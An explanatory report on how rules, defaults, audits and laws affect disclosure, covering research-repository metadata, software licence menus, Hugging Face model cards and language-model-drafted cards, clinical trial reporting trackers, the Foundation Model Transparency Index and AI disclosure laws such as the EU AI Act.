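Figshare and Zenodo, two general repositories for research, both host conference posters but have different rules for describing them. Gasimova, Mensah-Kane and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Scientific Poster Sharing and Reuse*, examined the metadata of 14,387 posters on Figshare and 24,734 on Zenodo:

| Field | Figshare | Zenodo |
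|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Mandatory; nearly all posters have them | Optional; 54% have them |
| Version number | Automatic; nearly all posters have one | Optional; 8% have one |

The rules may not explain the whole gap, because the two sites have different users and some universities run their own repositories on Figshare. A field can also be filled in without adding much information. Few researchers revise a poster after the conference, so most of the automatic version numbers probably just record a first version.

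Zenodo also has optional fields for the conference's name, dates and location, which would help people find a poster. Gasimova and colleagues found that researchers often leave such fields empty.

A much larger body of evidence comes from DataCite, an organisation that registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for datasets. DataCite's *Overview* of its metadata rules divides the fields into mandatory, recommended and optional ones. Strecker (2022), in *Quality of metadata describing research data and the influence of repository characteristics*, checked 606,091 DataCite records from 47 repositories, registered up to July 2020:

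| Level | How often the records used the fields |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Seven of eight fields were in every record |
| Recommended | Eight of 35 fields were in more than half of the records, including a description (89.3%) and a subject (66.9%) |
| Optional | Licence information was in more than 80%; other fields were much rarer |

The eighth mandatory field, resource type, was missing from some records because earlier versions of the rules did not require it. Of the 83 fields, 53 appeared in fewer than 5% of records.

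This pattern doesn't clearly show that making a field mandatory gets people to complete it, because the mandatory fields include the title, creator, publisher and year, which almost every uploader knows. DataCite could require these fields partly because they were easy to complete. Uploaders might complete a mandatory field for a dataset's known biases much less often.

The licence figure also shows that an optional field can be completed almost as often as a mandatory one. Some large repositories probably ask for a licence themselves or add one automatically. A single repository's form can strongly affect the totals, since the largest one supplied 170,201 of the records. Within a typical repository, about half of the records used the same combination of fields, which suggests the form matters more than how diligent each uploader is.

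Uploaders' motives also affect how much they fill in. ARL, an association of research libraries, found the same split between mandatory and other fields at a university repository called DRUM. It attributes the split to uploaders who use the service just to "get a DOI" and supply only what they need to get that identifier.

A repository may hold information that has no obvious place in DataCite's format, so an empty DataCite field doesn't always mean that the uploader left something out. *Metadata conflicts and their impact on DataCite metadata completeness* (Strecker, 2026) examines how conflicts between metadata standards affect the completeness of DataCite records from eight repositories in the geosciences and social sciences.

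### Entries that are present but not valid

A mandatory field can be filled in without giving any information. DataCite advises repositories that can't supply a mandatory value to enter a standard code that in effect means "unknown". This is better than an invented answer because a program can count the codes and exclude them.

Biologists have tested whether entries are valid as well as present. BioSample is a US database that describes the biological samples used in experiments. *The variable quality of metadata about biological samples used in biomedical experiments* sets out three tests for its records: whether each attribute's name comes from a recognised vocabulary, whether BioSample's own dictionary includes that name, and whether the value is of the right kind. The value for "phenotype" (an organism's observable traits), for example, should be a term from a particular published list,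 so "see paper" would count as present but fail the third test. Strecker's 2022 paper cites work on biomedical metadata as evidence that quality varies between repositories even within one research area.

A repository could run the same checks during an upload and reject invalid entries. On a model hub, this would work for fields with a limited set of answers. Software could refuse a licence that isn't on a list, or a parent model that doesn't exist on the hub. It would help much less with a mandatory limitations field, where someone could just type "none known".

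### GitHub's licence menu

GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, tried a menu for choosing a licence in 2013. Without a licence, other people can read code but have no clear permission to use it. That April, a lawyer named Aaron Williamson presented a scan of about 1.7 million GitHub repositories, the oldest 28% of the site. Only 14.9% had a file identifying a licence, according to The Register's *Study* (2013), though the counts in the article work out at 13%.

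A few months later GitHub added a licence menu to the page where people create a repository. GitHub's *Choosing an Open Source License* announced the menu together with a new website explaining in plain language what each licence allows. Users could skip the menu, and GitHub's *Open source licensing* told them they did not have to choose a licence.

The share of repositories with a licence rose sharply in mid-2013, according to a chart from GitHub (2015). WP Tavern's *GitHub Launches Licenses API to Help Open Source Developers License Their Code* puts the share at around 15% just before the menu and notes that it began to fall again after the rise. GitHub says the share stayed around 20% throughout the site's history, so even with a menu, about four in five repositories had no licence that its software could detect.

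The menu probably caused at least part of the rise, because the three licences it featured all became more common at the same time. But GitHub launched the explanatory website together with the menu, developers had been arguing publicly about missing licences for months, and there was no comparison group to separate their effects from the menu's. The later decline may mean that the effect wore off, or that GitHub attracted more people who were storing exercises and experiments and saw no need for a licence.

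Williamson's figure is also a poor baseline for GitHub's because he counted licences mentioned only in a README, which GitHub's software ignored. These made up 28% of the licences he found.

In *Open source licensing at GitHub*, Ben Balter of GitHub explained that the company thought the real obstacle to licensing was that many developers found licences intimidating and confusing. GitHub could have applied a licence by default and let developers remove it, but this would have filled the field without reducing their confusion.

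### A licence that nobody chose

npm, a tool for sharing packages of JavaScript code, did use a default. Its command for starting a new package entered a short permissive licence called ISC unless the developer changed it. In RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026), the analyst firm found that ISC was 31 times more common in a database of software packages, most of them from npm, than on GitHub.

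Packages and GitHub repositories differ in other ways. Version 2 of the GPL, a licence with stricter conditions, was 34 times more common on GitHub than among the packages. But RedMonk attributes ISC's prominence to npm's default, and it is hard to think of another reason for developers to favour ISC so heavily among the packages.

A default licence is riskier than a default version number because it can give strangers permission to use the work. Some developers will have granted that permission without noticing. npm (2026) removed its default licence in July 2026, so the field is now absent unless the developer adds it. Any fall in the share of new packages with a licence will roughly indicate how many developers had never chosen one.

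### Hugging Face's tools

Hugging Face relies mainly on optional templates and forms, including a card template and a metadata editor, which is a web form for the card's main metadata fields. It also adds some facts to dataset pages automatically. Its software detects from the files whether a dataset contains text, images or audio, and turns a link to a paper into a searchable tag.

None of this has made it common to state a licence. Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues collected metadata in 2024 and 2025 for *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research* and found that at most about a third of models had a stated licence. Even models whose owners had entered nothing carried an automatic region tag, such as "region:us", so checking whether each model had at least one tag would show full compliance.

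In December 2022 Hugging Face released a card-writing tool, new templates and a guidebook. Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, tracked cards before and after the release, up to September 2023, for repositories with at least three likes:

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Repositories with a card | Stayed slightly below 90% |
| Average length | Increased from around mid-2023 |
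| Cards with a section on risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics | Rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over three years |
| Repositories naming training data in the metadata | Fell from 40% in 2021 and 2022 to about 30% |

The tool could hardly raise the first figure because nearly all of these relatively popular repositories already had cards. The increase in length came about half a year after the release, and Schölzel says the tool may or may not have caused it. The hub was also changing quickly at the time, with activity surging from late 2022, around the releases of ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Developers rarely updated finished cards, so a new template would mostly have affected new models.

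Training software has had a clearer effect, since it generated half of the randomly chosen cards that Choi and colleagues examined. But the software has no record of why the developer wanted the model or where the model might fail.

Hugging Face could require a card for every model, as it effectively does for applications on Spaces, but developers could comply by writing a few lines of configuration and no explanation.

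### What a Croissant file contains

Croissant is a standard format for dataset metadata that lets different hubs and machine-learning tools read the same description. A Croissant file is structured text with three main parts. One gives general facts, such as the dataset's name, description and licence. Another lists the files. The third describes the records inside them, including what each column of a table contains. A program can use this information to load the data without custom code for that dataset.

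Hubs can generate much of the file from the data itself. Suppose the company behind triage-mini publishes its training messages as a table with two columns, "text" and "urgency". Software can detect that the first column contains text and the second contains whole numbers from 1 to 3. It can't determine whether 1 is the most or least urgent, who assigned the numbers, or whether the patients consented. It can copy a licence only if the dataset card gives one.

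The "Responsible AI" fields that NeurIPS now requires cover some of these questions, but a person has to fill them in.

### How a language model drafts a card

Language models can do more than earlier tools because they can read a paper and summarise it. Using them to produce the hub's missing cards would save much of the hundreds of thousands of hours that writing them by hand would take.

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* presents a system called CardGen, which drafts a model card from a research paper and the README of the model's code repository. The card has 31 questions in seven sections. For each question, the system works as follows:

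1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It reads the section titles in the paper and README and picks the sections most likely to contain the answer.
3. It writes a provisional answer from its own knowledge. The system uses this guess only as a search query, to find passages with a similar meaning.
4. It writes the final answer from those passages, after an instruction to act as a developer, an ethicist or a project organiser.

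Human raters compared cards for 50 models. For each one they had the human-written card and drafts from seven language models, four of which are left out of this table:

| Average score | Human | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 4.99 |

The eight scores for each quality add up to 36, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so they are almost certainly average rankings, with 8 the best. Human-written cards came last for completeness and first for accuracy, just ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Rankings don't measure how many errors a card contained, so the best drafts could have been nearly flawless or just better than the others.

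Hugging Face's staff had rewritten the human cards in this test, so a typical developer's card would probably have been even less complete. But the generated cards were usually over 4,000 words, which may be more than a user looking for one fact wants.

All seven language models kept closer to their sources when summarising test results than when describing bias, risks and limitations. The researchers used GPT-4 to score how well the retrieved passages supported each answer. GPT-4's own drafts scored 86 out of 100 for test results and 64 for bias, risks and limitations, while Claude 3 Opus scored 85 and 71. Some other answers had even less support, such as Claude 3 Opus's basic descriptions of the models being documented, which scored 50. The researchers also warn that if a paper exaggerates how good a model is, the generated card will repeat the exaggeration.

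Earlier attempts had more basic problems. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) found that language models often answered from memory instead of from the paper and named datasets that did not exist.

### Errors and gaps in newer drafts

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, more source material. For each of 48 popular models on Hugging Face, they supplied the repository's readable files and any associated paper, but left out the existing card and the weights. They told Gemini to cite a source for every fact and to write "Insufficient information" if it couldn't find an answer.

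In 26 of the 48 drafts (54%), a jury of language models found no incorrect sections. In the other 22, it found between one and three. These figures may overstate the drafts' accuracy, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the two main jurors, the researchers did not check the verdicts by hand, and a section that reads "Insufficient information" is unlikely to count as wrong.

About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were guesses, as when one draft inferred a model's language speciality from its name. Some of the mismatches came from inconsistencies in the developers' own materials. The draft for Whisper, a speech-recognition model, stated that the model divides sound into 80 frequency channels. A careful human could have made the same mistake, because the paper also gives 80, while the configuration file for that version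 lists 128.

The generated cards had different gaps from the human ones:

| Section | Empty in human cards | Empty in generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 29% | 52% |
| Training datasets | 6% | 35% |
| Caveats | 6% | 25% |
| Requirements for loading the model | 63% | 38% |
| How the developer prepared the training data | 42% | 15% |

Gemini was better at finding technical details that developers hadn't copied onto the card. It did worse on licences, probably because developers on Hugging Face often state the licence only on the card, which the researchers had removed.

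The model's paper was by far the most useful source. When Toma and colleagues repeated the test without the paper for the 26 models that had one, Gemini found nothing about unsuitable uses for 19 and nothing about caveats for 14. Most models on the hub are in a worse position than these 48, which came from the 1,000 most popular and had unusually long cards. Suryani and colleagues found that very few models link to a paper.

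Rearranging an existing card is easier than writing one, but it also led to invented text. In a separate test, an earlier Gemini model moved the contents of the same 48 cards into a standard template. It kept a median of 93.8% of the information but added unsupported material to 10% of the sections, most often those on intended users and ethics. It tended to list "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" as users when the developer had named only some of them or none. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of the ethics section as though it were the answer.

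A larger test found that language models leave out much more than they invent. In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten language models drafted cards for 2,541 models and datasets from the papers alone. The best, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rarely contradicted its source but omitted 21% of the expected fields on model cards and 30% on dataset cards. On average, the ten language models included more than 70% of the expected fields for basic details and performance, but fewer than half for ethics and maintenance.

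The ranking of the ten models is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues also used language models to write the reference cards, and Qwen3-30B-A3B selected the evidence for those cards, which may have given it an advantage. Human experts did check a sample of the references.

The models in all these studies are older than the best ones available in late 2026. The newer models probably misread fewer numbers, but they still can't find an answer that nobody has written down.

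### Which facts only the developer knows

| Fact | Where software can find it |
|---|---|
| Size, architecture and file format | The model's files |
| Training settings | A record of the training run |
| Parent model | A comparison with the weights of known models |
| Published test results and limitations | A paper, if there is one |
| Weaknesses that nobody has looked for | New tests of the model |
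| Intended use, undisclosed training data, consent, unpublished test results | Nowhere, unless the developer supplies it |

New tests are the most promising way to go beyond what developers have written. CardGen and the newer systems only summarised existing documents, but an AI agent with access to a model's weights could test the model on different kinds of input and report where it fails. Testing costs more than summarising, and someone still has to decide which failures matter. An agent's tests could show that triage-mini handles Spanish messages badly, but not whether the clinic has Spanish-speaking patients.

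Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check. The list of sections marked "Insufficient information" may be the most useful part of such a draft, because it shows the developer which questions remain. For triage-mini, these would include where the training messages came from, whether the patients agreed to their use, and what the clinic should do when the model is wrong.

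## Do public audits and rankings raise disclosure?

Public audits have raised disclosure a great deal when someone with power over the organisations used the results. At twenty British universities, the share of drug trials with results due that had posted them rose from about half to more than 90% after a public tracker exposed the gaps and a parliamentary committee demanded the missing results. Rankings without such backing have had weaker effects. Companies disclosed a lot of new information for the main index of AI companies in 2024, but fewer than a third of those contacted for the next edition agreed to submit a report.

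An outside auditor can measure how much each organisation discloses and publish a ranking that names them, though it can't fine anyone or reject a paper. The ranking may embarrass a university that cares about its reputation, or a company that doesn't want to finish below a rival. It may also give a parliament, regulator or funder a list of names to act on.

### How Oxford's trackers decide that a trial is overdue

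The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs one public tracker for trials that fall under FDAAA and another for drug trials on Europe's older register. Both use the registries' own records to work out which trials should have results by now, and show how each sponsor is doing. The rules for the two are slightly different:

American tracker: overdue after = primary completion date + 12 months + 30 days

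European tracker: overdue after = date the trial ended worldwide + 12 months + 4 weeks

The extra weeks allow for the time registry staff take to post a sponsor's results. If a trial's results were due on 10 March 2026, the American tracker would list it as overdue from about 9 April.

The American registry doesn't show what kind of delay a sponsor has obtained, so the Bennett Institute's tracker assumes that every certificate of delay gives the full two extra years. The tracker is stricter about other things. It doesn't count journal articles, because the law requires results in the registry's own tables. If a sponsor never enters an actual completion date, it uses the anticipated one, as the law does.

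The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* shows the fines that the US government could have imposed alongside the trials. The calculation assumes that the FDA warned each sponsor the day after its deadline, which the FDA almost never does, so the total reflects the government's unused power to fine sponsors rather than what they owe.

On the European register, sponsors' names are entered as free text, so the same university can appear under several spellings. The Bennett Institute sorted the names by hand so that each sponsor's trials appear together. The main ranking shows only sponsors with at least 50 trials, but visitors can search for any of the thousands of others.

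The European tracker can miss overdue trials. If a trial's record shows that it has finished in every country but gives no worldwide end date, the Bennett Institute labels the data "inconsistent" and does not count the trial as overdue. In 2018, 29.4% of the trials marked as completed had no completion date, according to Medical Xpress (2018). A sponsor that neglected its records could therefore look better than one that kept them up to date, although a national regulator or the register itself was sometimes at fault.

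### British universities and the parliamentary letters

Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) introduced the European tracker in a study of 7,274 trials that were due to report results, of which 49.5% had done so. Companies had reported results for 68% of their trials, compared with 11% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

In January 2019 the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than fifty British universities and other public bodies, asking them to post all missing results on the European register by that summer. The chair said the committee would then hold a public hearing and invite those still failing to report to explain themselves.

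Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, followed 20 universities that receive large amounts of public medical research funding. Adding up the trials in their table gives the second row below:

| | October 2018 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the universities' reporting rates | 29% | 91% |
| Due trials with results | 119 of 232 (51%) | 737 of 796 (93%) |

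The improvement looks larger in the first row because that row gives every university equal weight. Manchester, which had reported neither of its two due trials in 2018, counts as much as Dundee, which had reported 50 of 61.

The number of due trials also more than tripled in under three years, which is hard to explain by new trials alone. Universities probably added missing end dates while tidying their records, which would have led the tracker to count old trials it had missed. If so, they had reported less than 51% of their finished trials in 2018, and the real improvement was larger than the second row shows.

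The European rule had applied since December 2016, so the legal duty alone had not been enough to get results reported. The tracker wasn't enough either, at least not quickly. It also covered German university hospitals, which had results for only 41% of their due trials in December 2020, six months before the British universities reached 93%.

Emails from the European Medicines Agency could instead explain part of the improvement. The agency began emailing investigators about overdue results in 2018, and reporting across the whole register rose from 49.5% to 83.6%, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*. But the emails don't easily explain why British universities improved so much sooner than German ones. The most likely reason is the committee's letters and the campaigning around them.

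The same universities did much worse on the American registry, which the letters did not mention. In October 2020 they had posted results there for only 10.2% of their trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials without results on that registry and identified a legal duty to report for only four of them. The universities seem to have fixed only the reporting that parliament asked about. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the letters from that of the law, because both applied to the European register and neither applied to most of the American entries.

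The tracker counts late results as reported, so the 93% doesn't show that universities now report on time. Their written policies improved less than their records did. By 2020 only six of the 20 had policies that fully met the World Health Organization's standards. Imperial College London didn't change any policy, but it started running workshops and reminding researchers when results were due. The European register can't show whether these habits lasted, because Britain stopped adding new trials to it in January 2021 after leaving the EU.

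### German universities and their dashboard

German university hospitals caught up later, raising the share of their due trials with results on the European register from 41% (223 of 541) in December 2020 to 79% (647 of 813) in October 2022, according to *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* (Franzen, Carlisle and colleagues, 2023).

Those researchers attribute the increase to a combination of the legal duty, the Oxford tracker, academic campaigns and media attention. They also built a public dashboard that compares 35 German university hospitals on seven practices, such as registering trials before they start and posting results. The dashboard can't explain the increase, because they collected its data in November 2022.

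Regulators had also become more active. The EMA gave national regulators lists of overdue trials. A survey by TranspariMED, the campaign group Bruckner founded, identified six countries whose regulators were contacting late sponsors, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Seven countries in the survey, including Germany, had a legal framework for the reporting duty. Some of the seven had not yet set a penalty, and most of the rest had set maximum fines of €25,000 to €50,000.

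Nobody has tested whether the dashboard changes behaviour. Its designers interviewed university leaders and other experts, some of whom worried that readers might misinterpret the figures and that a public version could harm a hospital's reputation. These worries suggest that publicity can put pressure on a university, but also that auditors have to get the figures right. Compiling the data took about ten hours of manual checking for every 100 trials.

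### Private feedback and randomised tests

One of these hospitals, the Charité in Berlin, tried private feedback. For *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (2025), Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues sent 92 investigators a one-page report on each of their trials, 155 in all. Each report used ticks and crosses to show which practices the trial had followed and gave instructions for fixing the rest. The researchers sent three reminders and said they would check the trials again after three months.

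Investigators mostly liked the report cards, but few acted on them. Within a year, six trials had added a link to a published paper, and one of those had also posted its results. The study had no control group, and some of the trials had finished up to eight years earlier, so the staff who knew the data may have left. Still, an email from colleagues who could not publicise or punish a failure seems to have given investigators little reason to do the harder task of posting results.

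Randomised tests have found that private messages can help. In the test on American sponsors, emails led to about ten more sets of results for every 100 clinical trials. The researchers disguised the reminder as a survey about why the results were missing, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (2014). Having to think of an excuse may have prompted some recipients more than an ordinary reminder would.

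The German trial registry tested reminders on 756 registrations that researchers had started but never finished. It randomly assigned them to an email warning about the consequences of not registering, an encouraging email or no email. After five weeks, researchers had completed 11% of the registrations that got an email, compared with 4% of the others. TranspariMED's *New study suggests that simple nudges could improve clinical trial registration* reports that the wording made no clear difference. Finishing a registration takes far less work than posting results, so the test is only a rough guide to how reminders would affect disclosure of results.

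Neither experiment compared a private message with public naming, so the evidence for publicity comes from before-and-after figures like those from Britain, where several things changed at once.

### UAEM's outreach to 39 sponsors

The campaign group UAEM combined the two approaches by using the American tracker to pick 39 sponsors with many overdue trials and contacting them directly. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that the sponsors' compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Several institutions improved notably, while others stayed the same or got worse.

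Without a comparison group, it is hard to credit the outreach with even this small increase. The share of due trials with results was already rising, by five percentage points in the 16 months between the Oxford audits of 2019 and 2021. Over three months, that would be:

5 percentage points ÷ 16 months × 3 months ≈ 0.9 percentage points

If that pace still held, and if UAEM's figure is in percentage points, a little under half of the increase would have happened anyway. The natural increase could have been larger among these 39 sponsors because they had more overdue results left to post. Small sponsors can also change an average across sponsors a lot, since posting one result adds ten points for a sponsor with ten due trials but only a fifth of a point for a sponsor with 500.

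The outreach may have worked better at a few institutions than the average suggests, and three months is a short time to prepare results. UAEM could have learned more by choosing 78 sponsors with poor records and contacting a random half of them. That test would be harder to run now, because the FDA sent its own mass reminders on 30 March 2026.

### Europe's second audit

Europe's new register is a more recent example of regulators acting on an audit. After the audit by Bruckner's team, the EMA promised to publish quarterly reporting rates, and it has now begun to do so. Bruckner reports that fewer than 10% of due trials lack results in the latest figures.

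The share of trials without a scientific summary has fallen from 20% in the audit to under 10%, which is a good improvement, though some of it may come from newer trials that have become due since then. The audit's higher figure of 42% is not a fair comparison because it counted every trial that had not fully reported, and regulators still don't seem to check what the documents contain.

A team in Poland runs a separate dashboard for the same register and gets a different compliance rate, possibly because outsiders lack full information about extended deadlines. The disagreement is useful because the EMA now has to defend its figures against another set. The audit also exposed an obstacle to enforcement. One national regulator had told Bruckner that it couldn't identify overdue trials, so it could hardly have enforced the rule. The EMA has since fixed this problem.

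### An index of AI companies

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score large developers on 100 indicators. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example. One covers how much hardware the company used to train its model, and another covers whether outsiders assessed the model's risks. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The researchers then send each company its scores so that it can dispute them or clarify its practices.

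The index has changed in almost every respect since it began, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, explain:

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
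| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the other six | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 edition is the best evidence that an audit can get AI companies to disclose more. The researchers asked companies to fill in a report, and in response the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those indicators earned a point, these disclosures account for most of the 21-point rise in the average score. Without them, the average would have been about 41, only four points higher than the year before.

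Several companies gained points simply by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data. Others revealed for the first time how much computation and what hardware they had used, details that companies often treat as trade secrets. Some also set up internal processes for preparing the report, which might have made later disclosures easier.

Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 but only 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped participating.

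### Did AI companies become less transparent?

Probably some did, but the fall in the average from 58 to 41 greatly exaggerates it. The 2025 edition included four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49:

(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

The newcomers therefore account for roughly half of the fall. Several companies in the 2024 index also dropped out. The researchers replaced some indicators and required more detail on others, so a company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points.

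Looking at the same companies in both years removes the effect of newcomers and dropouts, but not the effect of the new indicators:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

If harder indicators were the only cause, these changes would probably be more similar. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it didn't submit a report, but Anthropic didn't submit one either and lost only five points. Meta submitted one and still lost about half of its score. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

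The clearest sign that companies are disclosing less comes from AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers. In 2024 it published the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues compared the same facts in both years, so new indicators can't explain the change.

IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest in any edition, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Its score shows that a developer can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand more documentation than people who use a free chatbot. The three top scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all focus on business customers.

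Competition for rank seems to have had less effect on the best-known companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

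### Why some audits changed behaviour

Repeating an audit is not enough to raise disclosure. The American tracker has named sponsors and updated its rankings since 2018, yet the share of trials reported on time did not rise between the 2019 and 2021 audits. The FDA sent few letters during those years, so a sponsor near the bottom of the ranking risked little more than embarrassment.

Repeating an audit did help when someone was waiting for the next result. The British committee set a deadline, promised a hearing, and could see from the European tracker's monthly updates which universities had responded. A single audit in 2018 would have identified those that were behind, but would not have shown whether they later did what they had promised.

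Repeating an index is harder for AI because the subject changes so quickly. Researchers who keep the same indicators miss new practices, such as training on text generated by other models, but changing the indicators makes it hard to tell whether a company has improved. They could avoid much of this problem by keeping a fixed core of indicators and reporting the score on that core separately.

Naming individual trials probably matters too, because university administrators can see on the tracker which ones need results. The index also gives companies specific gaps to fill, but only for one flagship model each. Most audits of Hugging Face report percentages across thousands of models, so no particular developer is held accountable for them.

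The largest improvements came where the people reading the audit had power over the organisation, and they can be people inside it. When Johns Hopkins audited its own trials and assigned staff to fix the problems, the share of trials that broke registration or reporting rules fell from 44% in 2015 to 2% in 2020, according to Franzen and colleagues. A funder could do the same for the researchers it pays. Germany's research ministry planned to monitor whether its grantees publish their trial results and was discussing sanctions for those who don't, according to TranspariMED's *German research ministry*.

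All the large gains in trial reporting also had a legal duty behind them, so an audit of a purely voluntary norm may achieve less. The main counterexample is the 2024 index, whose researchers got a lot of new information by asking companies they had no power over, but far fewer companies agreed when they asked again. The index may have more lasting influence through lawmakers. Wan and colleagues say the EU's AI Act incorporated work from the first edition into its transparency requirements for general-purpose models, which companies can't decline as easily as a researcher's questionnaire.

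## What have laws requiring AI disclosure produced so far?

Laws requiring AI disclosure have led large companies to publish documents they probably wouldn't have published otherwise, but most of those documents lack detail. The best record comes from the EU, where researchers found four of the required training-data summaries in January 2026 and 80 by early December, four months after regulators gained the power to fine companies. Of the 64 summaries they had graded, 46 got a C or C+ for transparency. Older rules with weak enforcement have produced less, and ordinary uploaders on public hubs face little risk from any of these laws.

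These are the main rules already in force:

| Rule | Duty | Who must comply | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Known compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Post yearly bias audits of hiring software | Employers that use certain automated tools | City consumer and worker protection department | $1,500 per violation | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |
| UK algorithmic transparency records (policy, not law) | Publish a record of each significant tool | Central government departments | Central government | None | 33 records by January 2025 |
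| US federal AI inventories | List uses of AI every year | Federal agencies | White House budget office | None | 37 agencies listed over 1,700 uses in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Publish a summary of training data | Providers of general-purpose models | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 80 summaries found and 46 models without one, December 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Post a high-level summary of training data | Developers of generative AI for public use, including those who substantially modify it | Nobody named in the law | None specified | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have posted statements; no full count |
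| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report on new frontier models | The largest developers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No full count |

### Hiring software and government AI

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year and to post a summary of the results online. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

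The 4.6% isn't a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were required to publish an audit. The law covers only tools that largely replace or guide a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, or it may not use such a tool.

The state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city had done little to settle the question. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Few applicants would know to complain, since they can't easily tell when software has rejected them.

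Governments have also been slow to document their own AI. Britain made transparency records compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had listed a total of about 1,200 uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given full information about every use. Agencies listed more uses in 2024, but that may be because they were using more AI.

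### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts documentation duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and offers it in the EU. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the European Commission's working definition of such a model as one that can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Commission's guidelines also cover models that turn text into images or video.

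Providers have four main duties:

- prepare technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products with it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Outsiders can check little besides the public summary of training content, because providers can meet most of their other duties with confidential documents, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

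Open models get a partial exemption. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and basic technical information, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the explanation for other companies. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of open models still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that all providers of general-purpose models must publish the summary.

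The summary follows a six-page form that the Commission issued in July 2025. The provider states who made the model and what kinds of data they used, then answers questions about each source: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and text generated by other models. A final section covers how the provider respected copyright owners' wishes and removed illegal content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the provider must post the summary on its website and wherever it publicly distributes the model, no later than the day the model goes on the EU market.

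The EU's disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, could not enforce it until August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

### How many providers published a summary?

Almost no AI developers published the required summaries in the first six months. Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web, model repositories, legal pages and technical reports in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although several of these companies had released new models since the duty began. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

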